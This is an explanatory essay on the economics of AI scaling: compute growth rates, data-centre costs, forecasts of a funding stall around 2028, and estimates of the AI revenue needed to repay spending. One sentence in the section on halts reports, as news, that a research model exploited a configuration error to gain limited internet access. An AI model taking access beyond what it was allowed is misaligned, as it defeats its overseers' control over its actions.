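# Whether AI scaling will continue, and the argument that it will stall for lack of money

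## What is being scaled, how fast it grows and what it costs

AI scaling is the practice of making AI models more capable by training and running them with more computing power and more data. Since about 2010, the computation used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year. At 4x a year, it grows about a millionfold in ten years. Some of the growth came from better chips, but most came from higher spending, and the largest data centers now cost tens of billions of dollars each. Some people expect this growth to stall because investors will stop paying, some expect electricity or chips to run short first, and others expect it to continue until at least 2030.

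### Training, inference and scaling laws

People in the field call computing power "compute". For a single model, the word means the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications). The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5e26 FLOP, or 5 followed by 26 zeros. That estimate and nearly all the growth rates in this field come from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Having one source makes the growth rates easy to compare, but it also means they share any errors in Epoch's methods.

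A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and the training software adjusts the numbers after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the software strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The compute used in both stages counts towards the total.

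Inference means running a finished model for users. A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for inference every time the model answers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that a model's lifetime inference compute will be comparable to its training compute. Training and inference compete for the same chips, and that competition has increased. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing 3 to 4x a year while demand for them seemed to be growing about 10x, though this comparison is rough.

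A scaling law is an observed regularity in training. Each time a developer multiplies training compute by a fixed factor, and raises model size and data to match, the part of the model's prediction error that training can remove falls by roughly the same proportion (a power law). The improvement is therefore predictable, but if the factor is ten, each further step needs ten times the compute of the last. The law covers only prediction error. It does not establish which abilities will appear at which error, or whether customers will pay enough for them to cover the cost. Epoch AI makes the somewhat broader claim that once a task starts to improve with scaling, it tends to go on improving, but declines to say how much scaling would produce a system that matches skilled people at every cognitive task.

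### The factors behind the growth

The compute in one training run is a product of four things:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{spending on chips} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{share of chips in the run} \times \text{length of the run}$$

Spending on chips here means the value of all the chips available to the developer, and computation per dollar is price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI leaves out a fifth factor, the fraction of their peak speed at which the chips actually work, for which it has figures for only 22 models and finds growth of about 1.1x a year. Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates.

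If training compute grows 4x a year and price-performance improves 1.4x, the other three factors together must grow 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.9x. If runs also get 1.4x longer each year, spending and the share of chips together need to grow only about 2x. If runs stop getting longer, those two together must grow the full 2.9x, and a developer that already gives most of its chips to one run can achieve that only by spending more.

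This second case may be close. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models (those among the five largest at their release) has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense (its median estimate is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2). A developer commits to the chips and training methods available when a run starts. Because these keep improving, a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with better ones. If the trend continues, frontier runs would reach the limit in May 2027, but the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it. They could make up for the limit on training time by adding chips, either in larger clusters or by spreading one run over several sites.

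Epoch AI's own breakdown of the growth since 2018 uses slightly different factors. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. These multiply to about 3.6x, a little below the 4.2x Epoch measures directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. By these figures, more chips accounted for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for about a quarter.

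A faster chip can also be more expensive, so price-performance can improve more slowly than speed per chip. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has improved 1.35x a year (1.25x to 1.47x), which would mean that chip prices have risen by about 4% a year. Combining the two sets of figures gives only a rough estimate, since they cover different periods, but it suggests that the cost of the hardware behind a frontier run has grown about 1.8x a year. Longer runs also use that hardware for longer. With this included, the cost of a run has grown about 2.7x a year, which fits Epoch AI's finding that most of the growth since 2010 came from increased spending.

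Outsiders know least about the remaining factor, the share of a developer's chips that goes to one training run. Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives a partial breakdown. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this and free users at most $640 million, so at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. But research includes many experiments that never become a product, and Anthropic does not disclose how much it spent on the final training run of any model.

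### The measured rates, and why they differ

Growth rates for AI compute range from 2.5x to 5x a year, depending on what is measured. Several of these rates come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of the institute's findings, and the rest come from other Epoch work.

| What grows | Growth per year | Period | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, AI models generally | 4.4x | since 2010 | Epoch AI, undated |
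| Training compute, frontier language models | about 5x (4x to 6x) | since 2020 | Epoch AI, undated |
| New AI chip capacity per quarter | about 2.5x | since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3x (doubling every seven months) | since August 2024 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
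| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | recent years | Epoch AI, November 2026 |

The figure for new chips shows the slowest growth. It measures additions, not the total in use. Epoch AI estimates that additions grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5x a year since. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025, but if additions keep growing at 2.5x a year, its growth will gradually fall to the same rate.

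Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a few years because each one uses a small share of it. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity while in progress, and it expected that capacity to grow 2.3x a year. If training compute grew 4.5x a year and runs stayed the same length, then in five or six years a single run would need every leading AI chip in the world.

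Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Individual companies' compute is growing quickly too. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From this Epoch infers that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000, then 400,000, then 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of AI computing capacity. Power roughly tripled each year, while compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt.

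So OpenAI grew faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it, and a share cannot pass 100%. Epoch gives a deliberately naive illustration in which two companies together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Well before then, either the leading developers would have to slow to the chip industry's growth rate, or the chip industry would have to grow faster.

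Spending and compute can grow at different rates because prices change. A developer that triples its budget gets more than three times the compute if chips have become cheaper, and less if rents have gone up. Rents rose in 2026, and Epoch reports that the hourly price of AI chips was up about 30% by May, most likely because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. So Anthropic's compute may not have grown 4x even though its spending did. Anthropic also started from a much lower base than OpenAI, at $433 million in 2023, and has been catching up.

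The growth rate for the largest data centre is based on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI varied its estimates at random to allow for errors in them, the result ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. The record also rises in jumps. Epoch's list starts with about 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024, and in June 2026 it expected Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, to reach about 1.1 million that July. It then expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to trend around the turn of 2028 with sites of more than three million. A flat year in this series would therefore be weak evidence that money was running out. The largest site is also not necessarily the largest training cluster, since an owner can divide one site among several jobs or, though this is still uncommon, link several sites for one job.

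Training compute is the most important of these series, but it has the weakest data for 2026. No public estimate appears to exist for the closed models that the leading developers released that year, and Epoch AI describes its own data on such models as limited from early 2025 onwards. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at 4 to 5x a year would put the largest training run of late 2026 at around 4e27 FLOP, but nobody has measured it. The evidence that training compute kept growing through 2026 is indirect. Developers had more chips, in larger sites, and paid much more for them.

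### What it costs

A typical AI data centre with one gigawatt of power, enough for a medium-sized city, costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers are the largest expense. Almost all of the money is therefore needed before the site earns anything. Epoch AI estimates that a similar campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and capital costs of about $35 billion.

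Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent computing capacity instead of paying these sums themselves, so the rent is what appears in their accounts. They rent chiefly from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), whose capital expenditure has been growing about 70% a year. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion at an annual rate. A separate calculation from Anthropic's amended prospectus gives about the same figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the nine months to September. That implies about $18.8 billion for the nine months and, after subtracting the first half, about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

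OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's figure, by contrast, is an expense it has already booked.

### Halts, stalls and slowdowns

Predictions that scaling will "stop" can mean different things. In a halt, compute does not grow at all. In a stall, it grows about as fast as hardware gets cheaper, which is 1.35x or 1.4x a year. A slowdown is anything between a stall and the present trend. Over five years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, the same increase Epoch AI projected between the largest models at the time of its forecast and those of 2030. Growth of 2.5x a year multiplies compute by about 100, and a stall multiplies it by about 5.

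If spending on chips stops growing, companies that own their chips can still expand their compute for some time. Suppose that yearly additions to the world's stock of AI compute have been growing 2.5x a year, and that buyers then hold their spending flat while price-performance keeps improving 1.4x a year. If no chips wear out, the stock grows by about 84% in the first year, 64% in the second and 55% in the third, because each year's purchases are large relative to the existing stock. Growth then gradually approaches 40% a year. A developer that rents chips is less protected. If its budget stays flat, its compute grows only as fast as rents fall, and rents were rising in the first months of 2026.

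Growth could slow because lenders, shareholders or customers decline to pay for the next round of expansion. Another possible cause is a shortage of physical inputs such as chips, memory, electricity or buildings. These causes can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both lead to fewer new data centres than planned. Chip rents should help distinguish them, since rents fall when a lack of money leaves owners with chips they cannot rent out, and rise when chips are scarce, as they did in early 2026. Rents are an imperfect guide, though, because a shortage of finance two years earlier can also leave too few chips today.

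The third cause is a decision by a government to restrict training or by a developer to hold back for safety. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

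## The argument that spending cannot keep growing past about 2028

The case for a stall in the late 2020s starts from the fact that more compute has mostly meant more money. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Training compute grows 4 to 5x a year mainly because developers spend more each year. Cheaper hardware contributes only about 1.4x.
2. Spending on AI cannot grow much faster than the economy for long.
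3. Investors will stop increasing it long before it reaches the size of the economy, unless AI brings in very large revenue.
4. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper.

If the revenue does not come, growth falls from at least 4x a year to about 1.4x once the next expansion costs more than anyone will pay.

Growth in AI spending must slow eventually, almost as a matter of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. If it grew 70% a year, as the hyperscalers' total has been doing, it would pass 10% of world output in under five years, even if the world economy grew 5% a year. The leading developers are used to even faster growth. Once they can no longer gain share from other users of AI chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require the world's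 AI capital expenditure to more than double every year. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. That exception would not help if AI revenue disappointed, because an economy that AI had made much larger would already be paying for AI.

The predicted date of the stall depends on the claim about investors, which is also the easiest claim to doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence published in February 2026, makes the claim without the date. By its estimate, the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million and the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so each further gain takes a larger investment. Consumers on average don't trust AI much, and many companies struggle to adopt it. If the investments fail to generate revenue, developers may cut them sharply, and growth in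 training compute "would slow substantially". The survey also gives an example of technical progress that apparently wasn't profitable. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

Its technical supplement says that trends in chip production would allow a training run in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, while continuing the existing trend in training compute would require only 10,000 times. There will probably be enough electricity too. Both judgements assume that investment continues. The supplement says it is unknown whether it will, and that this is a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are hard to predict. The same chapter presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and treats all of them as plausible.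 They range from stalled to accelerating progress. A significant drop in investment is one possible cause of the stall, and disappointed investors contribute to the scenario in which progress slows.

### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov dates the slowdown by estimating the cost of the systems that train frontier models. A training system here means all the chips used in one training run, along with their networking, buildings and power equipment. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations.

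| Year | Training system | Cost | Peak speed, FLOP per second | Compute of one run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips (GPT-4) | not given | 7e18 | 2e25 |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 1e20 | 3e26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | $22–35 billion | 1.1e21 | 4e27 |
| 2028 | on trend | $140–150 billion | 1.5e22 | 5e28 |
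| 2030 | on trend | $770–900 billion | not given | not given |

The compute column assumes runs of three and a half months, with the chips working at 40% of their peak speed. The costs are much higher than the $500 million per run in the *International AI Safety Report* because they are the prices of buying the systems, and a run occupies a system for only a few months of its working life.

The ranges for 2028 and 2030 come from two versions of the same calculation, and the argument does not depend on which one is used. In the post, Nesov prices Abilene at $22 billion to $28 billion, finds that costs are growing 2.35x a year, and gets $140 billion for 2028 and $770 billion for 2030. A shorter version puts the Abilene price as high as $35 billion and rounds the growth to 6x every two years, which gives $150 billion and $900 billion.

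In the table, the compute used in a training run grows about 14x every two years. If costs grow 6x over the same period, the remaining factor of 2.3 must come from hardware that does more computation per dollar. Nesov checks this against chip prices. In 2024, a chip that could do 1e15 operations a second cost about $45,000, including its share of the surrounding infrastructure. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000 on the same basis but does 2.5e15 operations a second, which works out to $22,000 per 1e15. Performance per dollar therefore improved 1.42x a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's long-run figure.

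From 2022 to 2028, training systems become about 2,000 times faster. How long the next factor of 2,000 takes depends on whether money is still contributing:

$$\text{at 14x every two years: } 2 \times \frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 14} \approx 5.8 \text{ years}$$

$$\text{at 1.4x a year: } \frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 1.4} \approx 22.6 \text{ years}$$

A second 2,000-fold increase in compute would therefore take more than 22 years instead of six, and would arrive around 2050. This is what Nesov means by saying that scaling would become 3.7 times slower, though compute would still grow every year.

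Nesov calls a $140 billion system borderline plausible and thinks a $770 billion one probably can't be built unless AI has first crossed important capability thresholds. To judge what revenue would justify such sums, Nesov used today's tech giants as a guide. Selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world brings in around $100 billion a year. A company of that size could perhaps sustain a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings and power. If AI could do a good part of the world's paid work, the relevant market would be tens of trillions of dollars a year, and $770 billion would look affordable.

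This is a rough way to set a limit, but changing the limit moves the date only a little. At 2.35x a year, costs rise tenfold in 2.7 years. If the true ceiling is ten times higher than Nesov's, spending reaches it around the end of 2030 instead of in 2028. The stall can be avoided only if revenue keeps growing about as fast as costs.

The cost trend itself is less certain. It is based on two data points, and the later one was a forecast when Nesov wrote. That forecast has held up well so far. It implied a system equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips in 2026, the size Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach that July. The 2028 row requires the equivalent of 15 million.

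Nesov calculated that scaling would stall if AI had no transformative commercial success before the money ran out. In the comments, Nesov reported not particularly expecting that scenario but being unable to confidently rule it out.

### How fast compute would grow after the plateau

Readers of *Slowdown After 2028* mostly accepted that growth would slow and argued about how much. One commenter pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink as competitors caught up, which could cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60% and give buyers more compute for the same money.

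Nesov replied that cutting margins helps only once. An H100 in a large cluster cost about $49,000 in total, including about $34,000 for the server. Even if 90% of the server's price were profit, removing all of it would save 62% of the total. Developers could then buy about 2.6 times as much compute, a gain that ordinary hardware progress delivers in 2.8 years, which is a small part of the 22 years. If margins fell before 2029, the gain would add to growth that was already fast and make the slowdown afterwards look steeper. According to a later reply in the discussion, Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so removing it would be worth less than one year of hardware progress.

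Another commenter estimated the growth in training compute from chip supply instead of dollars and price-performance. This estimate multiplies the growth in computation per square millimetre of chip, the area of chips produced worldwide, and the share of those chips used in one training run. For the next three years, the commenter estimated 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or a little over 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x. After that, the share could not keep rising, but production might grow 1.3x a year and chips might improve 1.2x a year, for a combined 1.56x. The commenter suspected that Nesov's 1.4x was too low because it left out economic growth and falling margins.

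Nesov largely agreed, and reached nearly the same number from the dot-com boom. The largest projects of around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the leading AI company of 2050 similarly has three times the yearly budget of the leading company of the late 2020s, and spends two years' budget on one system, that system costs about $840 billion. On these assumptions, investment grows about 1.1x a year after 2028 and compute grows about 1.55x a year, so compute completes its second 2,000-fold increase around 2045.

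The exchange moved the date by five years and left a slowdown of about threefold. Nesov added that growth would probably be uneven, with "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base. Such a slump could push compute growth below 1.55x for several years, which a two-decade average would not show.

Another objection is that 1.4x may be too optimistic as a floor. Chip makers fund improvements in price-performance from research budgets that have grown along with their sales, so one commenter argued that hardware progress could slow if spending on AI chips stops growing. Nesov treated 1.4x as a historical anchor more than a prediction and accepted that the stall would be deeper if the trend broke. However, chip research takes many years to produce results, so the boom of the 2020s may still be improving hardware in the 2030s. None of the commenters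 had data that could settle this.

Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) revises these figures. It estimates that the largest model of 2026 took 1.3e27 FLOP in its first stage of training, and projects 2e28 for 2028 and 2.2e29 for 2031. Training compute would then grow 3.9x a year until 2028 and 2.2x a year afterwards. The 2028 figure is less than half the one in the 2025 post, even though the new estimates assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs at least twice as fast on the same chips as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed in the old ones.

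Growth after 2028 is higher than in the original, though, in large part because Nesov no longer assumes that spending levels off in 2028. The 2028 model trains on 3 gigawatts of chips and the 2031 model on 11. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, those systems would cost about $115 billion and $420 billion. The second figure is three times the ceiling in the 2025 post. Each leading company would have 10 gigawatts in total at the end of 2027 and 40 at the end of 2030, or about $1.5 trillion of data centres for one company. Nesov scaled these totals from a forecast of global AI compute by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. They are estimates of what the industry might build, and they don't establish that anyone can pay for it.

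In a separate comment, Nesov partly explains the change of mind. Reinforcement learning had taught models more than expected, which made it more likely that AI companies would reach $100 billion in yearly revenue before 2030, and plausible that they would reach even $1 trillion by the early 2030s. Supply chains would then take until about the mid-2030s to build what that money could buy. The argument about funding would fail in that case, because the speed of construction would limit scaling instead.

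### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that uncertainty about returns is enough to slow the growth of spending, even if investors still have money, because it makes them cautious and slower to invest.

Because investors are unsure what more compute will earn, it makes more sense to scale up tenfold, release the resulting products and see what they earn before deciding about the next tenfold. Going straight to a thousand times more compute would cost at least a thousand times more, and a wrong guess about the returns would be ruinous. If investors were sure that more compute would be profitable, they ought to invest everything at once. One economic model of AI, GATE, implies that the best level of AI investment today is $25 trillion, a result that Edelman and Ho call dubious. Investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief in early 2024 when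 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise far less than that, $7 trillion, for AI infrastructure.

Each of those rounds takes longer than the last, because larger projects require kinds of construction that take longer. Edelman and Ho define the lead time as the time from planning an AI model to deploying it, and estimate it as follows.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time, years |
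|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Individual projects vary a lot around these figures. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was scheduled to take four to five years. Most of the two years for upgrading a chip factory is spent waiting 12 to 18 months for machines, largely from the Dutch company ASML. The estimate for a new factory includes about three years of construction, plus time for permits and preparation.

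Edelman and Ho conclude that the lead time grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in compute. The table supports this. A straight line fitted to its six rows, using the middle of each range and placing renting at $30 million, rises by almost exactly one year per tenfold step. But much of the slope comes from the row for a new chip factory, and without that row it drops to about nine months. This is close to the eight months that Edelman and Ho use in their closing paragraphs, where they allow that the true figure could be as low as four. They never reconcile the eight months with the year.

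Edelman and Ho start from OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and assume growth of 2.2x a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

It isn't obvious where the five years come from. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67x increase, or about 1.8 tenfold steps. At one extra year per step, the final project would take 1.8 years longer than a project today, which would put the cluster in about 2032. Edelman and Ho explain that the delays accumulate, so presumably each round of investment has to wait for the one before it. But with tenfold rounds, as in their account of cautious investors, the first round would take one year longer and the remaining one 1.8 years longer. That adds up to only 2.8 years, which would put the cluster in about 2033.

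The sum comes close to the published result if investors decide about once a year. Growth of 2.2x is about a third of a tenfold step, so with a year of delay per tenfold step, the first yearly round takes 0.34 years longer, the next 0.68, and the three after that 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71. These delays total 5.1 years, and the cluster's cost reaches about $770 billion. On this reading, the delay depends as much on how often investors pause as on how slow construction is. The total would be 3.4 years with the essay's eight months per tenfold step, and 1.7 years with four months.

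The assumption that rounds wait for each other is the weakest part of the argument. If a company orders its next data centre before the last one has opened, the longer lead time delays it only once. The leading developers have been ordering early. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was already forecasting "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, at least five times what it had at the end of 2025. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with both Amazon and Google. Neither company had waited to see what the previous generation of sites would earn over its lifetime. Rapid revenue growth may have reassured their backers, in which case the pauses between rounds would return if revenue disappointed.

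Edelman and Ho raise some objections to their own argument. Better benchmarks might let investors predict what a model will earn before its release, and developers can start on permits before the funding is in place. With enough political will, a government could also pay to shorten the schedule. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, though they are less sure how large it will be.

Growth since the essay appeared has been faster than its starting assumption of 2.2x a year. That figure comes from OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. The essay applies it to the value of OpenAI's whole stock of compute, which is not quite the same quantity. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 was about triple that of 2025. Redoing the calculation from $15 billion in 2025 with growth of 3x a year gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2029 without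 delays. With the yearly pauses, the date is around 2034, only about a year earlier than under the essay's growth rate.

One good year is also weak evidence against longer lead times. Construction at Abilene began in 2024, so much of the capacity OpenAI was paying for by 2026 came from decisions made before the essay. If Edelman and Ho are right, the effect should appear around 2028, when projects costing tens of billions of dollars that started in 2025 and 2026 are due.

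### Taking a larger share of existing chips

Both arguments concern the building of new capacity, but a developer can also grow by taking over chips that other companies are using. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so in principle their combined compute could grow three- to fivefold without anyone making another chip.

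The range is wide because nobody knows how many chips were actually running. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were in use, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. In September 2026 Epoch AI published central estimates for each developer at the same date, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
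|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI add up to about 3.5 million, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million. Including the laboratories inside Google and Meta raises the total to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's researchers work back from electrical capacity and spending, and some of their uncertainty ranges involve guesswork, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies divide their chips between frontier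 AI, advertising and recommendation systems and, in Google's case, outside customers.

A developer can quickly gain a larger share of existing compute. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The chips were already installed, so the data-centre construction lead times in Edelman and Ho's table hardly applied. Edelman and Ho also expected that developers could keep training runs growing 5x a year for another year or two after growth in their total compute slowed, by giving training a larger share of that compute.

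The leading developers can keep gaining share for several years if the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling, as in Epoch's two-company illustration. If total spending stopped growing, they could do so for much less time. Under the earlier assumptions for a stall, a group that held a quarter of the chips and kept quadrupling its compute each year would have more than half after one year and would need more than the world's whole supply before the end of the second. Other users would keep some of the chips, so the developers' growth would slow sooner than that.

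Gaining a larger share of existing compute also costs money. The agreement with xAI commits Anthropic to as much as $15 billion a year, more than its compute bill for 2025, and Epoch suspects that the price includes a large premium. A developer can do this when construction is slow or when the hyperscalers cut their building plans. It doesn't help a developer whose own backers have stopped paying, unless so many rivals have also lost funding that rental prices collapse. Most of the chips would then go to whoever still had cash, which might well be Google.

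## The argument that AI revenue will not repay the spending

Funding stalls when investors stop believing that the next, larger round of building will pay for itself. Sceptics think AI's revenue already gives investors reason to doubt it. Few deny that AI is useful. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who produced the best-known estimate of what AI needs to earn, expects AI to create a huge amount of value, but he also called the boom a bubble in which investors would lose money. Others think the developers are overvalued. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion when the company was seeking $2 trillion, and called its planned share sale the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026".

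### How much revenue would be enough

Cahn starts from Nvidia's sales of AI chips. In September 2023, in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $200B Question*, the reasoning was that every dollar spent on a chip requires roughly another dollar to run it in a data centre. Whoever buys the computing power also needs a profit margin, which Cahn sets at 50%, so the total doubles again:

$$\text{required revenue} = \text{Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales} \times 2 \times 2$$

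When Nvidia was selling $50 billion of chips a year, the estimated revenue needed to repay AI spending was $200 billion. Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* (2024) raised the estimate to $600 billion in June 2024. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised it to $1.5 trillion in July 2026, and also reached that figure by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026.

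Cahn's $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole working life. If the equipment lasts five years, it needs to earn $300 billion a year. Revenue must also repay the purchases of earlier years, and Cahn's total for every year since the launch of ChatGPT is about $3 trillion, or $600 billion a year over five years. Cahn expects the Nvidia version of the calculation to become too low, because it leaves out chips that Google and others design for themselves and because memory has become much more expensive.

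The consulting firm Bain estimated in *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) that meeting demand for computing in 2030 would take $500 billion of capital expenditure a year. Bain put the capital expenditure that cloud companies can sustain at about a quarter of their revenue, so spending $500 billion a year would require $2 trillion in annual revenue. It calculated that revenue would fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all the computing they run on their own premises to the cloud and reinvested all their savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research.

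Bain has replaced its $800 billion figure, which people still quote, with a much larger one. In September 2026, it projected that spending on AI infrastructure might reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, which would need $6 trillion in yearly revenue (Rai, *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres*). Existing kinds of consumer and business services might supply up to $1.8 trillion of this, leaving a gap of $4.2 trillion. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* lists Bain's suggestions for filling the gap: up to $200 billion from search and advertising, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines, $900 billion from robotics and simulation in industry, and $2.7 trillion from new products such as drugs and materials. Almost half of the required revenue would therefore come from products that mostly don't exist yet. Bain isn't predicting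 failure, but it says AI must open up new sources of growth as well as raise productivity (Quinn, 2026, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*).

The third well-known figure is $650 billion, which JPMorgan's research department calculated in November 2025 as the approximate annual revenue needed for a 10% return on AI investment. It expected that investment to exceed $5 trillion over five years. *AI Infrastructure Demands $650 Billion in Annual Revenue for Viable Returns* puts the revenue at about 0.58% of world output. *How is AI being monetized*, which J.P. Morgan Asset Management gave investors in January 2026, expresses it as $35 a month from every iPhone user.

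| Estimate | Spending | Revenue needed | Revenue per dollar of yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | $5 trillion over five years | $650 billion a year | $0.65 |
| Cahn, July 2026 | $750 billion in 2026 | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | $2 |
| Bain, September 2026 | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | $6 trillion a year | $4 |

These estimates of the revenue needed for each dollar spent differ by a factor of six, and the lowest and highest both look wrong as tests of whether the spending pays. JPMorgan's estimate of $650 billion a year on $5 trillion of spending is too low. A 10% return would take $500 billion of that, leaving $150 billion a year to run and replace the equipment. Even with no running costs, $650 billion a year would give a 10% return only if the assets lasted about 15 years, which is longer than anyone claims AI chips last.

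Bain's ratio is probably too strict, because it describes what cloud companies have usually spent and isn't a break-even point. Equipment makes up an unusually large share of an AI data centre's costs, so its owner can afford to spend more than a quarter of revenue on it. If the sustainable ratio were a half, the revenue needed would fall from $6 trillion to $3 trillion and the gap would shrink to $1.2 trillion.

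### The calculation, with $700 billion of equipment

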